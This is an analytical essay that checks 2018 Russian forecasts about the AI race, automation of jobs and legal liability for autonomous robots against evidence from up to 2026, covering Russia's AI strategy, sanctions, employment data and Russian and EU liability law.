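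The forecast of a duopoly has held up. JPMorganChase calls the AI contest "fundamentally a two-country race", with the United States ahead in frontier models and computing power, and China strong in engineers, cheap models and energy. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) also placed the United States ahead, on an index with seven weighted dimensions. As of late 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones.

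Karelov reported that many experts expected Chinese authoritarianism to defeat American democracy within ten years because China dominated in data. He started from Lee's remark that deep learning was the only fundamental innovation in AI. Since deep learning needs data, he reasoned, whoever had the most had probably won already, and he said, without giving a source, that China had four times as much as the United States. The ten years are not over, but later developments have weakened this argument. The language models that have led the field since 2022 were trained mainly on web pages, books and code, which developers in both countries could get. China's huge stores of phone and payment records were of little use for training them.

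China's developers are closing in on the United States in AI models, but limited access to advanced chips remains a weakness and hinders wider use, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Computing power has therefore mattered more than national stocks of data. But if it were decisive on its own, export controls on chips would have left China further behind. Skilled researchers and more efficient methods seem to have made up for part of the shortage.

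Neocolonialism partly describes what happened to the other countries. Most of them do rely on American or Chinese models, and E-International Relations' *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future* also warns of a world of "AI haves and have-nots". But these countries pay mostly in money, for subscriptions and cloud computing, and the leading countries depend on some of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Downloadable models also weaken the comparison, since a country that has a copy can keep using it whatever the developer later decides.

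### Russia, the "special outsider"

Karelov calls Russia a "special outsider" in the AI race, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz. In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), Horowitz doubts that the race will be only between the United States and China, because AI is software with many uses and many countries will develop it. According to Karelov, Horowitz singled out Russia as able, like China, to compete for the lead.

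Karelov also trusted in Russia's habit of answering its rivals asymmetrically and in what remained of Soviet science. He thought Russia might combine AI with hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare or quantum computing. He gave no figures for Russian research, companies or computers, and said the question deserved a separate study.

Russia had no national AI strategy when the paper was published in 2018. Putin approved one in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. Under the revised strategy, Russia aims to increase its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop in 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, which takes between about 1,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The American company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 of them in 2024. Even if Russia meets its target, it will have a small fraction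 of the leaders' computing power.

Sanctions make the target harder to reach. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies cut off exports of advanced chips, and Russian chip designers lost access to TSMC's factories. Russia has its own language models, mainly GigaChat from the state-owned bank Sber and those of the internet company Yandex. But Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, by further training an open model from Alibaba. In January 2025 Reuters reported that Putin had told the government and Sber to cooperate with China on AI, and that Russia ranked 31st of 83 countries in an AI index by the British company Tortoise Media. Russia's position is closer to that of Karelov's dependent country than to that of his special outsider.

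His guess about weapons looks better. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence examined a Russian attack drone called the V2U and said it could search for and select targets by itself. The drone's computer was a Chinese-made board with an Nvidia module. Ukraine has an interest in publicising foreign parts because it wants tighter sanctions, but the design makes sense for a country short of computing power, since a drone needs only one small chip. But Ukraine has also put AI in its drones, so Russia isn't unusual among outsiders in this.

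In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), the economist Aleksei Kiselev blames Russia's weakness in AI on the war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists, and ultimately on weak property rights and courts. He quotes the historian Loren Graham, who told a Russian audience in 2016: "You want the milk without the cow." Shares in the state-backed social network VK lost more than 80% of their value in five years. Nebius, set up by Yandex's founder, signed a multi-billion-dollar deal with Microsoft, but it is based in the Netherlands. Kiselev dismisses GigaChat as a niche product, mainly for the Russian state sector.

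Kiselev's facts are more convincing than his general rule that countries ruled by a small circle are bound to stagnate technologically. China is ruled that way and is second in the world in AI. Sanctions, emigration and the lack of chips explain more of the difference between Russia and China. Kiselev also judges Russia mostly by commercial success, which is a poor measure of its drones.

Russian officials set themselves different goals. RT reported that Putin, speaking at Sber's AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026, said Russia would keep pursuing sovereign foundation models and must itself control their safety, quality and behaviour. He also promised to spread AI to all areas of the economy and people's lives, according to Sputnik International's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). Both outlets belong to the state, and these statements of intent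 don't show that Russia has made progress.

In the same speech, Putin qualified his 2017 remark about the "ruler of the world". He said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority and that people and autonomous systems have to work together, according to RBC (2026) in *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* ("Putin revised his words about the 'ruler of the world' in AI"). This view suits Russia, which has no leading model, though the war in Ukraine gives him some grounds for it.

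Kommersant reported another of Putin's arguments: Russia must train its models on domestic values, or millions of people will pick up foreign ones from AI. He called this a question of the sovereignty of "our thinking" (translated from the Russian). Karelov had expected the colonies of the AI age to lose their data, whereas Putin was worried about how foreign models would influence Russians.

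## What did it expect for jobs, and who would be liable for harm?

The last two essays in the collection by Karelov and colleagues move from rivalry between states to how AI would affect countries internally. Markotkin writes about work and Karliuk about the law.

### Where the job forecasts came from

Markotkin expects a restructuring of the world economy comparable to the First Industrial Revolution. He supports this with percentages, some much better founded than others.

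The best-known estimate is that 47% of American jobs risk being automated within 20 years. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University made it in *The Future of Employment* (2013), though Markotkin cites only the university's press release. With machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could do the work of each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgements, using nine measures of how far a job requires dexterity, originality or dealing with people. The model estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, and those above 70% employed 47% of American workers.

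Frey and Osborne estimated what would become technically possible, not how many people would lose their jobs. Their method also treated each occupation as a single unit. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked instead at the tasks that individual workers did and put the American figure at 9%. Markotkin also wrongly names plumbers and librarians among the most vulnerable. Frey and Osborne gave plumbers a probability of 35% and librarians 65%, both below their threshold for high risk.

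Markotkin's figures for 2015 to 2020 come from the World Economic Forum (WEF), which had surveyed personnel managers at 371 large employers. The WEF expected office jobs to shrink by 4.91% and manufacturing jobs by 1.63%, while computing jobs grew by 3.21% and architecture and engineering jobs by 2.71%. Markotkin also lists sales as a shrinking field, although the WEF expected about 300,000 more sales jobs. The pandemic made 2020 a poor test of the forecast. Before the pandemic, the United States gained computing jobs and lost office support jobs, as forecast, but its manufacturing employment rose.

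The claims about jobs that do not yet exist are the weakest. Markotkin writes that ten of the most sought-after professions of 2010 had not existed in 2004, and that the WEF found 65% of children now in primary school would work in entirely new professions. For the first claim, he cites *Shift Happens*, a slide show that spread widely online. The WEF took the 65% figure, which it called a "popular estimate", from the same slide show. The slide show was wrong about 2010, when the most common American jobs included shop assistant, cashier and nurse.

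Markotkin writes that up to 85% of the professions in demand in 2030 do not yet exist. He attributes the figure to "some estimates" (translated from the Russian) and names the computer maker Dell only in a footnote. The Institute for the Future, which wrote the report for Dell, got the number from experts at a 2017 workshop, who were referring to the jobs that "today's learners" would do. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2022) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that had appeared since 1940. For the 85% figure to be right, jobs would have to change more in 13 years than they did in those 78, which would be extraordinary.

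### Jobs in 2026

Thirteen of Frey and Osborne's 20 years have passed without mass unemployment. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put American unemployment at 4.0%. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people U.S. employers typically lay off or dismiss each month. The count leaves out people whom companies never hired, so it probably understates AI's effect on the young.

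Markotkin's list of safe jobs has held up less well than his general warning about employment. Citing the Oxford study, he lists doctors, psychologists, coaches, social workers, programmers, engineers, senior managers and creative professionals. He says such work was protected because machines were poor at perceiving and handling objects, thinking creatively and dealing with people. (RIAC's English version has "intuition" instead of "perceiving".) Handling objects is still the hardest of these for machines, so plumbers' jobs are now probably safer than illustrators'.

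Programmers are the clearest case. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reported that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science had fallen by more than 12% in a year. Over two years, it fell by 18% for undergraduates and 27% for graduate students. These figures reflect students' expectations rather than actual employment, and fewer foreign students may explain part of the graduate decline. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers kept their jobs.

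Frey and Osborne had been more careful here than Markotkin. They gave "computer programmers", who mostly write code to other people's specifications, a 48% probability of automation, and software developers, who design the programs, between 4% and 13%. Markotkin makes the same distinction for engineers, saying that automation threatens those who keep machines running but not those who design them, but he does not apply it to programmers. He does say that strong AI may replace engineers, managers, writers and artists in the medium or long term, so he was mainly wrong about timing.

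### Rich countries, poor countries and Russia

Markotkin reports that most researchers expect rich countries to adapt, though with some social tension and more inequality. New technology would create better-paid jobs, as the internet had. Automation and 3D printing would also make small local factories efficient, so companies would no longer need cheap labour abroad and would bring production home. Poorer countries would lose work they could not easily replace, because more of their people do low-skilled jobs and their institutions for protecting workers are weak.

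There has been little sign of this. Much of the production that left China went to other countries with cheap labour, such as Vietnam, and American factories employed about as many people in 2025 as in 2018. Language models have also changed which countries are exposed to AI. The International Monetary Fund's *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga et al., 2024) estimated that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income countries, where fewer people work in offices. Markotkin's mechanism may still apply to services, since a company that replaces a call centre in Manila with software has in effect brought the work home. Kolonin's fear that a minority would shut most people out of production does not depend on where the factories are.

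Markotkin thought Russia shared the risks of the poorer countries despite its better-educated population. Many Russians did routine work, and their productivity was less than half the American level. The threatened workers included "an army of many millions of bureaucrats and clerks", in RIAC's translation. Universities mostly trained engineers to run machines, and industry had no use even for the few who could invent something. If the government launched a mass automation programme, weak trade unions and widespread informal employment would make the effects harsher than in the West. Russia might also get more primitive technology because it would be catching up.

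So far Russia has had a shortage of workers rather than jobs. Its statistics agency put unemployment at just over 2% in late 2025, close to the lowest on record. The war drew men into the army and arms factories, many specialists emigrated, and the small generation born in the 1990s reached working age. Elsewhere in his essay Markotkin notes that a shrinking workforce makes automation more necessary. He has mainly developed countries in mind, but the remark describes Russia in the 2020s better than his warning does. His complaint about productivity still stands, since a shortage of workers does not make the remaining workers more productive.

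### The robot tax, basic income and retraining

Markotkin first considers a tax on robots to reduce the harm from job losses. Microsoft founder Bill Gates had proposed that if a robot replaced a worker who earned $50,000 a year, the state should tax the robot at a similar level. The tax would slow automation and fund support for workers who lost their jobs to it. Markotkin says South Korea became the first country to adopt such a measure, in August 2017, though he calls the tax "indirect". The article he cites is titled *South Korea 'robot tax' is no tax at all*. The Korean government had only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation.

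A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would reduce poverty, but Markotkin doubts that it would replace what people get from work. He fears crime and social exclusion, because low-skilled workers would lose their jobs first and are "unlikely to spend all of their permanent free time engaged in yoga". *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years worked on average 1.3 hours less a week than a comparison group. This makes mass idleness look unlikely, but the participants could still find jobs, and Markotkin worries about people who cannot.

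He also reports a more hopeful view, that automation may speed up growth enough to increase the number of jobs. A pull quote on RIAC's English page omits the words "some believe," which makes this view a flat prediction. His example is Amazon, which went from 1,400 warehouse robots to 45,000 without cutting staff. By 2025 Amazon had a million robots and still employed about 1.5 million people. But in October of that year, the New York Times reported internal plans to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033, so the example may not last.

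Markotkin considers all these measures too small. He wants governments to prepare comprehensive strategies and probably to retrain people en masse. He also wants Russia to reform technical education and help the most vulnerable groups, drawing on its experience with factory closures in single-industry towns. But mass retraining requires knowing what to teach, and he has already said that "no one really knows what to study". His proposal for targeted support is more practical, because a government can help people who have lost their jobs without predicting which jobs will come next.

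### When a self-learning machine injures someone

Karliuk begins with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A driverless car might face a similar choice between its passengers and pedestrians. Mercedes representatives reportedly said that their cars would put passengers first, and the German transport ministry replied that this would be illegal and the manufacturer would be liable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics. Karliuk also imagines China requiring cars to sacrifice whoever has the lowest social credit rating, but he offers no evidence that anyone planned this.

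The harder legal problem, he argues, is that a system which learns from the outside world can do things its makers could not predict, and liability law depends on predictability. For example, a delivery robot might learn from experience to save time by squeezing past people on the pavement, then knock over a pedestrian and break her leg. Nobody programmed the manoeuvre, and neither the maker nor the owner foresaw it.

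Ordinary property law would treat the robot as a thing with an owner. Karliuk sees a problem with this, because a thing does not usually act apart from its owner's will. He therefore turns to animals, which, like robots, act by themselves. Article 137 of the Russian Civil Code applies the general rules on property to animals, and under Article 1064 the person who caused the harm must compensate the victim in full. In the Russian text, Karliuk identifies this person as the owner of the autonomous agent, but the English version leaves that out.

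Comparing robots to animals does not help the pedestrian much. Article 137 applies the general rules on property to animals, so a robot treated as an animal is in much the same position as one treated as a thing. Karliuk does not mention that Article 1064 also releases from liability anyone who can prove that the harm was not their fault. An owner whose robot did something unforeseeable has a good chance of proving this.

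Karliuk also objects that criminal law does not allow courts to argue by analogy, and that lawmakers wrote the rules on animals mainly for pets, which do not normally hurt people. Some lawyers would compare more advanced AI systems to wild animals, for which the rules are stricter. (RIAC's translator took "more developed systems" to mean legal systems.) Somebody would then have to decide which robots count as wild, and strict rules might discourage developers.

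Another option is to make the robot itself a legal person, like a company. Karliuk shows that this status is not limited to people and companies. New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River in 2017, and India's Supreme Court recognised the Sikhs' holy book as a legal person in 2000. A court would not have to find that the robot had intentions, since it does not look for free will in a company either. But a company's acts always originate with people, even if nobody can identify them, and a robot's may not. A robot also owns nothing, so the pedestrian could win her case and receive no money unless somebody had insured the robot or given it funds.

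Article 1079, on sources of increased danger, suits an injured person best. People and companies whose activities are especially dangerous to others, such as those who use vehicles or machinery, must pay for the harm they cause unless they prove force majeure or the victim's intent. The owner could not escape liability by showing that nobody foresaw the machine's manoeuvre. Karliuk objects that it is unclear which AI systems count as dangerous. A driverless lorry surely would, and a program that gives bad medical advice probably would not. A court would have to decide on cases in between, such as a small delivery robot.

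He leaves out the manufacturer's existing liability under Russian law for defective goods. Article 1095 requires the seller or manufacturer of consumer goods to pay for harm caused by a defect, whether or not they were at fault. The pedestrian would have to show that the robot's learned behaviour was a defect. The article also does not cover goods bought for business use, as most delivery robots are.

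Karliuk doesn't choose between these regimes. He reports the view that nothing fundamental prevents holding autonomous systems responsible for their own actions, but doubts whether this is necessary or desirable yet. He thinks making programmers or users liable might work better but could slow innovation, so he calls for a continued search for balance. He closes with an example of what to avoid, a 17th-century case in which Russians exiled a goat to Siberia for something it had done.

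### From the 2017 resolution to European law

Karliuk writes most about the European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, which made non-binding recommendations to the European Commission. Parliament wanted a register of advanced robots, an EU agency for robotics and AI, and codes of ethics for engineers and research committees. It offered a choice between strict liability, which requires no fault, and liability for whoever had been able to minimise the risk. Liability would be proportionate to the instructions a robot had received and to its autonomy. Insurance would be compulsory, and a fund would cover uninsured cases.

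He does not mention the resolution's most disputed passage, although it bears directly on his discussion of legal persons. In it, Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Markotkin mentions the passage but says that the resolution would give robots legal personality, when Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the idea. The Commission never proposed it, and in October 2020 Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

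The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and requires developers and users of the riskier ones to take precautions. It does not give an injured person a claim to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims make such claims. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a breach of duty had led to the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

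The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, has much of the same effect. It covers products, including AI and other software, that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The pedestrian could sue the manufacturer without proving negligence. She would still have to show a defect and a causal link, but a court can presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for that behaviour, according to the directive's preamble, which directly addresses Karliuk's problem of predictability.

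The directive also eases a problem he raises in a different context. He describes an American defendant who received a long prison sentence with the help of an algorithm that predicted reoffending, and who could not examine its criteria because they were a trade secret. A robot's maker might likewise refuse to reveal how the robot learned to squeeze past people. The directive lets a court order the company to disclose the evidence while protecting its secrets.

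### Russia's law of 2026

Russia has not yet settled the question of liability. The digital ministry published a draft AI law for comment on 18 March 2026, according to the law firm KKMP. The draft defined four roles, each with its own duties: model developer, system operator, service owner and user. KKMP explains that a company that built its own service on another company's model would be an operator, and also a service owner if it let outsiders use the service.

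The State Duma adopted a much reduced version of the law on 8 July. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the drafters had removed the provisions on liability. The presidential council on civil legislation had complained that parts of the earlier text contradicted the Civil Code. The remaining provisions mostly support Russian developers. The law covers only large models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so it would not cover a delivery robot with a small specialised program.

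President Putin signed the law, and the government published it on 26 July, Interfax reported in *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Most of it took effect on 1 September. Speaker Vyacheslav Volodin called the law a framework in the Duma's announcement, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* ("Law on the development of AI technologies in Russia adopted"), and said deputies must return to its main provisions before the end of the year.

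The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), in *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* ("The State Duma adopted a law on artificial intelligence"), acknowledged that rules on who is responsible for harm caused by AI would come later. It quoted Roman Mezentsev, an IT and banking specialist, who wanted the law to state whether, when a model produces false information, the user, the company that deployed it or the developer pays. He also wanted bank customers to have the right to ask for a human review of automated credit decisions.

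In September the Prosecutor General's Office proposed dividing responsibility among the same three parties, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), in *В Генпрокуратуре предложили разделять ответственность разработчиков и пользователей ИИ* ("Prosecutor General's Office proposes dividing liability between AI developers and users"). The office held that AI itself bears no responsibility, which rules out the legal personhood for robots that Karliuk discussed. Experts at a law conference in Kazan suggested compulsory insurance for the owners of AI systems, the legal information service Garant reported. Under a 2024 amendment, Russia already requires companies that test AI in experimental legal regimes, where the state suspends some rules for them, to insure against harm to others.

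Outside those experiments, a pedestrian injured by a robot in Russia today would still have to rely on the Civil Code that Karliuk consulted in 2018. Her best argument would be that the robot was a source of increased danger.
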